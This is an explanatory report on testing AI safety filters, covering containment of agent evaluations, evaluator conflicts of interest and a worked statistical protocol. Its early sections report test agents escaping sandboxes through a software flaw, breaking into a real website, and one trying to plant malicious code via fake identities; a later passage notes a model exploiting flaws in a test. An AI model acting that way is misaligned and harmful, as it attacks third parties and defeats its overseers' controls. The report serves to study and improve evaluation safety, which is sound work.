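Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's official interface. In *Security Stress Test*, they found that the model's built-in safeguards blocked direct harmful requests but almost always failed under attack.

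AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test for which the UK institute had special access. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to measure what the models could do. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

Neither test measured a filter's effect. FAR.AI reported how the guarded system performed but did not test it without the safeguards. AISI did not do a matching run with the classifiers on, so its results can't show whether the classifiers would have prevented what happened next.

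In 10 of AISI's runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

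### How test agents reached real systems

The institute had deliberately opened the internet connection, but in other cases the agents were supposed to be isolated. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a narrow connection for installing software. The agents exploited an unknown flaw in the software that provided this connection and got onto the open internet.

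A simpler mistake caused an incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. According to OpenAI, Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which a model then broke into. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario.

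Break-ins during AI tests can go unnoticed. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three break-ins at real companies when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the companies learned of them from Anthropic. It also says that Meta confirmed a similar case in August.

The figure of three break-ins in 141,000 runs doesn't measure the danger of a connected test, because most of those runs may have had no open connection. AISI's rate of 10 in 122 isn't a general estimate either, because its task was difficult and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the permitted scope. But some agents went beyond the scope even with the right instructions.

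These were tests of agents that could run software. A baseline run that only asks questions and records written answers can't attack a website this way, but the unfiltered answers it collects might include real help with a weapon. The evaluator should keep these answers encrypted on machines with no internet connection, let only the graders read them, and delete them once the period for disputing the results ends.

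### What containment a baseline run needs

After the incidents, Anthropic asked all outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. For an agent test, the main steps are:

1. Run the agent in a sandbox that can connect only to the model, and keep the access keys outside it. Check this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
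3. Make sure that the task is solvable by permitted means.
4. State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt. Say "You should not access the internet" and not "You do not have internet access", because a false statement about the environment can lead a model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run, and stop it if it goes beyond the permitted scope.

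Limited internet access may be less safe than it sounds. OpenAI used AI agents to search for weaknesses in the services that gave its models this access, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In an open letter described by InfoCom, 499 signatories ask organisations to keep models with cyberattack abilities offline by default.

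Offline tests are less realistic, but stored web pages and simulations can reduce the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI built an "offline world" from stored web pages and considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation. AISI used simulations in September to study unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra. However, a model may recognise a simulation and behave differently.

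AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by the start of October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. It then resumed most of its testing.

Containment can also distort the comparison between arms. If the unguarded agent works offline and the guarded agent works online, the results will reflect both the filter and the internet connection. Both arms need the same sandbox, instructions and monitor.

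Even an identical monitor can hide part of the filter's effect, because it stops some of the harmful actions that the filter would have stopped. Suppose that there are 100 runs in each arm:

| | Runs with an attempted harmful action | Stopped by monitor | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Filter on | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The filter's measured effect is 7 percentage points if the evaluator counts only completed actions and 20 points if the evaluator counts attempts. The second figure is the better measure of what the filter does without the monitor. The evaluator should therefore count a run as harmful, in both arms, if the monitor stops it for a harmful action.

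Access keys need protection from people as well as from agents, because a stolen key to an unfiltered model would let the thief use a system that was never meant for the public. METR (2026) reported that someone had stolen one of its keys to an AI company's system. It found no wider break-in, but tightened its rules on storing credentials, increased its monitoring and added spending alerts where possible.

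### When the developer says the filter was set up wrongly

A developer whose filter does badly may reply, sometimes correctly, that the evaluator didn't configure it properly. Researchers have sent filters the wrong text, used prompts that didn't suit them and excluded verdicts they couldn't read. Irregular's open connection and AISI's faulty prompts show that experienced evaluators make mistakes too.

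But providers also cause errors. AISI, for example, received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions providers that switch to weaker models without notice when their servers are overloaded, and updates during a test that invalidate earlier results. An outsider may not be able to tell such a change from a fault in the test.

A good way to handle the objection is to agree on the settings in writing before the test:

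1. The evaluator drafts a settings sheet from the public documentation. It lists the versions, the threshold, the exact format of the text sent to the filter, the other protections in use, and how to count errors and unclear verdicts.
2. The developer has a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to correct the sheet. It also supplies 50 sample items with the verdicts it expects, but doesn't see the test items.
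3. The evaluator runs the samples. If the verdicts don't match, the two sides find the fault before the test begins.
4. Both sides sign the sheet, and neither can change it during the test.
5. The evaluator repeats the samples every day. An unexpected change in the verdicts suggests that the system has changed, so the evaluator investigates and reports the results before and after the change separately.

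If the developer refuses to take part, the evaluator can use the default settings and say so. That is still a useful test, because many customers will use the defaults too. If the developer recommends other settings, both are worth testing. If a filter works only with settings that a careful outsider couldn't find in the documentation, its customers probably won't find them either.

After the test, the developer should be able to correct factual errors but not veto publication. If the sheet specifies a threshold of 0.4 and the log shows that the evaluator used 0.5, that is a factual error, and the evaluator should repeat the affected runs. If the evaluator used 0.4 as agreed and the developer now thinks 0.3 would have been better, the result stands, but the developer can ask for another test at 0.3 with new items.

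The evaluator decides which corrections to accept and publishes the developer's remaining objections next to the results. The two sides should set the publication date in advance, so that a long dispute can't block publication. A short delay may still be necessary if the report describes a working attack, but the evaluator can usually publish the error rates on time and leave out the details of the attack.

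A developer that helps choose the settings might pick an unusually strict threshold for the test. The sheet should therefore commit the developer to the settings that customers get, which the evaluator can check from an ordinary account.

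## Conflicts of interest and who should run the tests

A conflict of interest is anything that gives the people running a test a reason to prefer one result over another. An evaluator with a conflict could go easy on the filter even if a signed settings sheet stops the developer from changing it during the test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that experts' interests can affect what they notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, even when they don't mean to favour anyone.

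### Six conflicts and the decisions they can bend

Pay is the most obvious conflict of interest. An evaluator whose fee depends on a good result has a reason to grade borderline answers as harmless and to stop the attacks early. A flat fee removes only part of this incentive, because the evaluator may hope for another contract or other work from the same client. Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud. Paying an evaluator more for each weakness it finds would create the opposite bias. A bonus for individual attackers who succeed, which Clymer and colleagues recommend, is less of a problem as long as someone else decides whether an attack worked.

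If the developer chooses the evaluator, it can influence every part of the test design without asking anyone to cheat. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is 10%, and five honest evaluators would report figures with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points because each uses different test items. A developer that hires all five and publishes only the lowest figure will typically report a miss rate of about 6.5%. If it already knows whose items suit its filter, it needs to hire only that evaluator. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one rating agency would go to another.

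An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access. Evaluators who want to test next year's model before its release need the developer's goodwill, so they may hesitate to keep looking for damaging results, or to publish one they are only fairly sure of. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites work arguing that researchers who rely on companies' computers and models feel this pressure even when nobody censors them.

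A developer that can veto publication can control which results the public sees without altering any numbers. It can release the share of blocked requests but hold back the baseline run, or delay a bad report until a new version of the filter makes it look out of date.

Staff who move between developers and evaluators can have conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that some evaluators come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are now testing. Either interest could lead an evaluator to judge a weakness less serious than it is. People who have worked together may also share assumptions about which attacks are worth trying, and these assumptions are harder to spot than a shareholding.

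Disclosure and recusal don't easily solve conflicts that come from ideological commitment. An evaluator who believes that AI could soon help terrorists kill millions may define harm broadly and treat false alarms as unimportant. Someone who sees filters as censorship may do the reverse. In Hu's cost formula, they would choose different values of λ, the relative cost of a miss. The evaluator can limit the effect of this bias by reporting both error rates at several thresholds, so that readers can apply their own λ. Bias in the choice of test items is harder to correct, so it is sensible to have people with opposing views review the definitions of harm before testing begins.

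### What sponsorship does to drug studies

Medicine has the most evidence on whether sponsors influence results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers. Each paper compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that were not.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as unsponsored studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of unsponsored studies were favourable on each measure, 64% of sponsored studies would have favourable results and 67% would have favourable conclusions.

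The review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and the sponsored studies more often had adequate blinding. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

The blinding result matters most for filter tests. A perfectly blinded test can still favour the sponsor, who may have chosen a weak comparator or decided which outcome to measure. A filter's sponsor could similarly compare it with a rival set to a badly chosen threshold, or use its result against the one attack it was built to stop as the headline figure. The gap between results and conclusions is also a reason to check a report's tables before believing its summary.

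The review doesn't prove that sponsorship caused the difference. A company may pay mainly for studies of products it already expects to do well, and the developer of a good filter is probably more willing to commission a test than the developer of a bad one.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised experiment can get around this problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports one from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, much as an AI company does when it commissions a test.

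The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, while the others continued as before. The new system made several changes at once:

1. The plant no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
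4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Their more honest reports also led the plants they audited to pollute less.

This is stronger evidence than the drug review because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. However, those plants got every part of the system at once, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Central payment might have achieved much less without the back-checks.

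All of the changes could be adapted to filter tests. A fund could assign evaluators at random and pay them a fixed fee, and a second team could repeat part of the work. Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 answers from a guarded system and marks 20 harmful ones as safe. If the second team regrades 100 answers chosen at random, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and with 200 answers the chance is 99%. One disagreement is weak evidence of bias, because honest graders also disagree. But if there are many disagreements and the first evaluator's grades favour the developer in nearly all of them, that would be a good reason to regrade everything.

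Some conditions in Gujarat will be harder to reproduce in AI evaluation. The auditors measured physical quantities against a numerical limit, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer gives meaningful help with a cyberattack. The regulator could impose the new system by law, while most AI evaluators work at the provider's invitation. Random assignment requires several qualified evaluators, and there may be only two or three for a specialised subject such as biological weapons. A provider can also update its filter overnight, so a back-check must use a frozen copy of the version the first team tested.

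### Direct evidence about AI is thin

Kalkar and colleagues say more research is needed on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgement. The existing evidence mostly shows that developers control test conditions, for example by limiting access or setting very short deadlines. This control makes bias possible, but the evidence doesn't show how large any bias is.

Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a set of tests in African languages whose creators used it to evaluate models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits for the work, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. As with Artificial Analysis's partnership with NVIDIA, these ties don't prove that anyone distorted a result.

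Researchers could measure the bias in filter tests with fairly little work. Suppose they collect 40 sponsored comparisons of four filters each. If the sponsors' filters were no better than the others and the tests were fair, the sponsor's filter would come first in about 10. If it came first in 25, either sponsorship affects results or better developers sponsor more tests. The researchers could tell which by checking how the same versions rank in unsponsored tests.

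### Who could run the test

No candidate is free of conflicts, but they have different ones:

| Candidate | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system, sees real traffic and can switch off any layer | Tests its own product and picks the figure to announce |
| Paid contractor | Can supply specialists quickly and keep secrets under contract | Wants the client to come back |
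| Rival laboratory | Has the skills and computing power, and a motive to look hard | Gains from a bad result and learns the filter's weak points |
| Industry body | Can apply the same test to many companies | Its members are the companies under test |
| Non-profit | Has no competing product and often wants to publish | Depends on donors and on access, and its staff may share one view of the risks |
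| University | Has a tradition of open publication and criticism of methods | Often relies on short grants and may lack secure facilities |
| Government institute | Doesn't need developers' money and may know about secret threats | Often has only voluntary access and is exposed to politics |
| Buyer | Suffers from both kinds of error on its own traffic | Usually can't remove a built-in filter or inspect it |

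Developers do know more about their own systems than outsiders do. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues weigh companies' conflicts of interest against the information and skills that an evaluation requires. They also point out that developing a test and conducting it aren't always clearly separate. An outsider who runs the developer's own questions therefore removes only some of the conflict. For example, when AISI tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests.

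Paid contractors most resemble the auditors under Gujarat's old system. Koivula and Tlaie add that many evaluation organisations are small, so losing one AI company as a client could threaten their survival. A large consulting firm depends less on any one client, but it may have more services to sell to the company, as Arthur Andersen did.

A rival laboratory would probably find more weaknesses than a friendly contractor, which makes it a useful attacker but a poor judge. Two laboratories that test each other could also tacitly agree to be lenient, since a harsh report may prompt a harsh one in return. Neutral graders and a fixed publication date would reduce both problems.

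Universities can run highly independent evaluations on small budgets. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, including one at two South African universities that used its own hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. They rated its independence as high, though its reliance on volunteers limited its size. Two other projects depended on temporary free credits, one from two providers and the other from five, and had to apply for each separately. A team that relies on such credits could test a filter once but might be unable to test the next version.

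Government institutes also differ in how much of a test they control. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint tests by an international network of these institutes, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model. The automated graders in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In a filter test run this way, an institute might know that the graders were misjudging answers in its language but be unable to rerun the test.

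Buyers have perhaps the best incentives, because a filter that misses too much or blocks too much loses them money or customers. But they often rely on the seller for data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside company for data about its algorithmic system and couldn't give the state's auditors complete and timely records. The results of a buyer's test also apply mainly to its own users.

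A university or a group of buyers could run most of the test without the developer if anyone can download or buy the filter separately. Testing a built-in filter requires the developer's help because the developer has to switch it off. In that case, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to operate the system while a non-profit or government institute that the developer didn't choose designs the test and publishes the results. Rivals could supply attacks, and a separate team could check the grading. This spreads the conflicts of interest across organisations that don't all want the same result.

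### Rules for individual evaluators

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI among the Forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, evaluators need at least the freedom to send the model their own queries, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. Kalkar and colleagues add that people should not take part if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being tested.

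SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published how it applies the standard:

- It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs and sometimes refuses payment, and it discloses which. Payment never depends on the results.
- It decides on the methods and writes its own public report. If its access was too limited to judge something important, the report says so.
- Developers see the report before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they can't remove results because they are unfavourable.
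- If SecureBio leaves anything out, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio also publishes separately from the developer, so the developer can't present the findings out of context. To guard against leaked questions, it keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on private and shared tasks.

SecureBio's access requests come close to what a filter test needs. It asks for a version of the model as similar as possible to the one customers will get, with its safeguards, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. The unprotected versions are meant to show what the model can do if someone defeats the safeguards. To measure the filter's effect, SecureBio would need a version with the safety training intact and only the filter removed.

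These rules deal well with pay and publication but less well with dependence on access, since a developer can respond to a critical report by not inviting the evaluator back. SecureBio also helped write the standard it follows. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators can't credibly certify their own staff or methods, so an outside body would have to check them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Staff would have to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

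Its four assurance levels describe how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first is the best current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, though this isn't yet feasible. A filter test in which the provider only states that it switched off the filter belongs near the bottom of this scale.

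### Taking the money out of the developer's hands

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their investment in general-purpose AI into a common fund. That would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies investing $19 billion to $100 billion a year. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, who would have to switch to a different company after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, could bring the first members together, and that an independent non-profit could run the fund.

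The plan is simple, but companies could stop contributing whenever they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the payments to be compulsory. Their system, designed for AI evaluations in general, would work roughly as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay fees into a pooled fund.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified and for what kind of work. It doesn't test anything itself.
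3. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a written plan. A committee first checks their competence and security, and compares prices only among those that pass.
4. The company can object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of expertise, but it can't choose a replacement.
5. The fund pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings.
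6. A different team reviews disputed findings, paid from a reserve that neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block.

Evaluators would also be barred from selling companies advice on fixing the problems they find. This rule is inspired by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law passed after the Enron scandal.

The proposal would let evaluators report that they had insufficient evidence, so a company couldn't pass by withholding what they needed. This would be particularly useful for filters. If a provider refused to allow a baseline run, the report could give the guarded system's harm rate and state that the filter's effect was unknown. At present, a company can advertise that harm rate without mentioning the filter's effect.

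Similar arrangements exist elsewhere. Public companies in the United States must fund the body that oversees their auditors. Drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency makes the decision. Meta voluntarily funds the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which protects its members from sudden cuts, but the board still relies on Meta for more money.

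A pooled fund doesn't remove every conflict. Whoever controls the fund would be an obvious target for lobbying, and evaluators would depend on the fund for work as they now depend on developers. Fixed payments also reward finishing a job more than doing it well, which may be why the Gujarat experiment needed back-checks. Kalkar and colleagues propose quality reviews of randomly selected evaluations for this reason.

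Several of the organisations behind AEF-1, *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper by Kalkar and colleagues carry out or promote AI evaluations and could benefit if laws required more testing. Their arguments may still be right, and the evidence from Gujarat supports central assignment and payment. But an evaluator's estimate of how much independent testing is needed deserves as much scepticism as a developer's estimate of how good its own filter is.

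### What the developers say

The Frontier Model Forum sees outside assessments as a supplement to companies' own safety work. Its report describes developers as bringing in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". In practice, this means the developer decides when the test happens and how far it goes.

The forum has reasonable arguments for caution. Few organisations can test the most advanced models securely, and their methods vary so much that results are hard to compare. The forum wants outsiders to receive only the information they need, because detailed knowledge of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. It also accepts that evaluators should be free to challenge the developer's assumptions and that the field still lacks a sustainable way to pay for assessments.

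OpenAI focuses on whether a test is valid. In its playbook, it asks evaluators to state exactly what claim they are testing, which safeguards were active, how much effort the attackers put in and how the evaluators checked for errors. It calls for strong attacks but warns that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

This is good advice even for independent evaluators, because an evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still send a filter the wrong text. But the playbook doesn't settle who should pay the evaluator or decide what to publish, and one of its examples shows why those questions matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could succeed half of the time on tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. The correction was sensible, but the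 reviewers' judgement roughly halved the result, so readers have good reason to ask who employs the reviewers.

### Laws and pledges

American states have started to regulate AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the position in autumn 2026, including one bill before Congress:

| Measure | Status | Who has to undergo a test | Rules for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large developers of frontier models, every year from 2028 | Competent and financially independent of those companies |
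| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody | May apply for state approval by showing expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Nobody, as it concerns auditors | Must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Volunteers only | State selects up to five for a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Licensed through the Department of Commerce |

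This summary includes no specific requirement to test safety filters and no mention of baseline runs or control groups. An Illinois audit might still cover filters, because it has to address catastrophic risks and a company may rely on a filter to control them. But an auditor could perhaps meet that requirement by reading the company's own test results, which would leave the filter's effect as uncertain as before. Much will also depend on how strictly Illinois interprets "financially independent", especially if companies keep choosing and paying their auditors.

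Kalkar and colleagues classify the Illinois law as focused on models and the Connecticut pilot as focused on systems. The Connecticut approach suits filters better, since a filter is separate from the model. Companies that pass the pilot's checks may be able to use the result as evidence in civil cases. This gives them a reason to volunteer, but also to prefer a lenient evaluator.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their organisations with access similar to employees', including to unreleased models. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide such evaluations. By mid-October, Reuters was reporting a dispute over how much the evaluators could publish. Kalkar and colleagues consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" vague.

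Evaluators inside a company could be very useful for filter tests because they might run the baseline themselves, read the filter's decisions and check that customers get the version under test. But they would also work every day beside the people whose product they are judging, on terms the company sets. The pledges therefore address the lack of access more convincingly than the conflicts of interest. To reduce those conflicts, the companies could let an outside body choose the evaluators and give up any veto over the error rates the evaluators publish.

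Independent testing is also far from standard outside the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Independent checks appeared mainly in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators already had experience with outside assessors. Only two documents in the sample, the EU's code of practice and a 2024 statement of the UK institute's approach, included human uplift testing.

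## A complete test protocol, worked through with numbers

This illustrative protocol combines the methods described so far into one test. It is not an established standard, and its results are invented. A company that runs a chatbot for IT staff is thinking of buying the fictional filter from the baseline test, which cut harmful answers from 50 to 20 per 1,000 harmful requests. A central fund assigns a university team to design the test, and the model provider switches the filter on and off.

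### The claim, the settings and the arms

The team starts by writing down the claim that, when placed in front of this model, the filter reduces harmful answers to written English requests about cyberattacks, fraud, explosives, and chemical or biological weapons, without refusing too many harmless requests. This is a system claim, so it needs a baseline run. The claim doesn't cover images, agents or other languages.

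The filter developer and the model provider then sign a settings sheet that freezes the model, the filter, the threshold and the account type. The test has three arms: the filter off, the filter on, and the filter replaced by a general model prompted with a policy. Every request goes through all three arms in random order on the same days. The analysts know the arms only as A, B and C.

### How many harmful requests the test needs

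Suppose first that each arm gets different, unrelated requests. If p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates, the number of requests needed in each arm is approximately:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of finding an effect if there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as expected. To distinguish a harm rate of 5% from one of 2%, the team needs about 585 requests per arm.

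Writing hundreds of unrelated requests is slow, so the team writes 10 variants of each scenario, perhaps a blunt question, a piece of fiction and a business email that all ask for the same thing. A model that answers one variant is more likely to answer the others, so the sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the team needs about 2,160 requests per arm. The same correction applies to repeated requests from one account.

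Treating related questions as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions were about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

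### Why the same requests should go through every arm

Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, whatever the arm. If each arm gets different requests, one arm may get more of the hard ones by chance. Running the same requests in both arms removes this source of noise. For 1,000 unrelated requests, the results might look like this:

| | Harmful, filter on | Not harmful, filter on |
|---|---|---|
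| Harmful, filter off | 14 | 36 |
| Not harmful, filter off | 6 | 944 |

The 958 requests with the same outcome in both arms give no evidence of a difference. Of the other 42, the filter apparently stopped 36, while 6 produced a harmful answer only with the filter on. The model happened to refuse those six requests the first time and answer them the second, so the filter didn't cause the harmful answers.

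If the filter had no effect, the 42 changes would be like coin tosses, with about 21 in each direction. McNemar's test checks this. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, it calculates:

- (b − c)² / (b + c)

The value here is 30² / 42, or 21.4, which is significant at the 5% level because it is above 3.84. With fewer than about 25 changes, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. If all the changes are in the same direction, six is the fewest that can be significant.

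The more consistent the model is, the more requests pairing saves. If the filter stops 3% of requests from getting a harmful answer and no requests get one only when the filter is on, the team needs about 260 unrelated requests. If the filter stops 4% but another 1% get a harmful answer only when it is on, the team needs about 435. If the results in the two arms were completely unrelated, the team would need about 590, and pairing would save nothing.

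A design effect of 3.7 raises the required number of harmful requests from 435 to about 1,600. The team writes 240 scenarios, 60 for each type of harm, and 10 variants of each scenario. The resulting 2,400 harmful requests include some extra for looking at each type separately. The team also collects 3,000 unrelated harmless requests that resemble the chatbot's traffic.

McNemar's test suits the harmless requests, but it assumes unrelated pairs, so it would overstate the evidence from the harmful requests, which include variants of the same scenario. For those, the team calculates the difference between the arms within each scenario and analyzes the 240 differences. The team could instead use a mixed model, which estimates how much the variants of a scenario have in common. NIST found that such models often measure uncertainty more precisely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model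 Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison to three or more arms this way, but warns that using a single estimate for how similar variants are in all scenarios is only an approximation if some scenarios have much more repetitive variants than others.

### The registered analysis plan

The team registers a dated analysis plan before collecting any results, so that nobody can choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for doing this in AI evaluations. It allows evaluators to depart from their plan if they document and justify every change.

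In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, published its guidance, *Best Practice*. It describes preregistration as also including approval of a draft report before the evaluator gets access to the model. For the filter test, this means preparing the results table with empty cells, which makes it harder to leave out an embarrassing row.

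The plan contains:

1. the main outcome, which is the average share of harmful answers with the filter off minus the share with it on
2. the secondary outcomes, which are refusals of harmless requests, results for each type of harm, and the comparison with the prompted model
3. the treatment of errors, such as repeating a request once after a server fault and reporting any that fail again
4. the statistical methods and the code
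5. the stopping rule
6. the decision rule

The network also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on separate items from those in the final test. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test, but says the split depends on the case. In a filter test, harmful answers are rare and the settings are already frozen, so that split would waste most of the items. The team instead uses 200 extra requests to tune the prompted model and check the grading instructions.

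### When to stop

If the team checked the results at five equally spaced points, testing at the 5% level each time and stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive would rise to about 14%. A developer that wanted a good result could exploit this by asking for a few more requests whenever the difference fell short of significance.

The simplest rule is to finish all the requests before anyone compares the arms. The team may stop early for reasons unrelated to the result, such as a change to the frozen system or a security problem. If the requests are expensive, the plan can allow one comparison halfway through, at a much stricter significance level such as 0.1%.

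### A decision rule that weighs misses against false alarms

Statistical significance doesn't tell the buyer whether the filter is worth having. Hu's cost formula for comparing filters can be adapted to the whole system:

- net benefit = π × λ × E − (1 − π) × R

As before, π is the share of harmful requests and λ is the relative weight given to a harmful answer. E is the filter's effect, and R is the increase in refusals of harmless requests. The buyer estimates that 1% of its requests are harmful and sets λ at 100. The filter passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the net benefit is above zero.

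The buyer also sets a separate limit for chemical and biological weapons, because a good average could hide a serious weakness there. The upper 95% confidence limit for the guarded system's harm rate in this category must be below 2%. Before registering this rule, the team checks whether any test result could meet it.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. The general form of this result is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3 / n.

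*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public safety tests. If a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful answers. Reducing that chance to 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts. The largest of the eight tests reviewed had 2,100.

The fictional test has 600 requests about chemical and biological weapons, but because they come from 60 scenarios, they provide only about as much information as 162 independent requests. Even with no harmful answers, the upper confidence bound on the harmful-answer rate would be about 1.8%. A filter could therefore just meet the 2% limit, but even a perfect filter would fail a 1% limit. To make a 1% limit attainable, the team would need about 1,110 requests grouped into scenarios in the same way, or 300 unrelated ones.

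### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker who adapts

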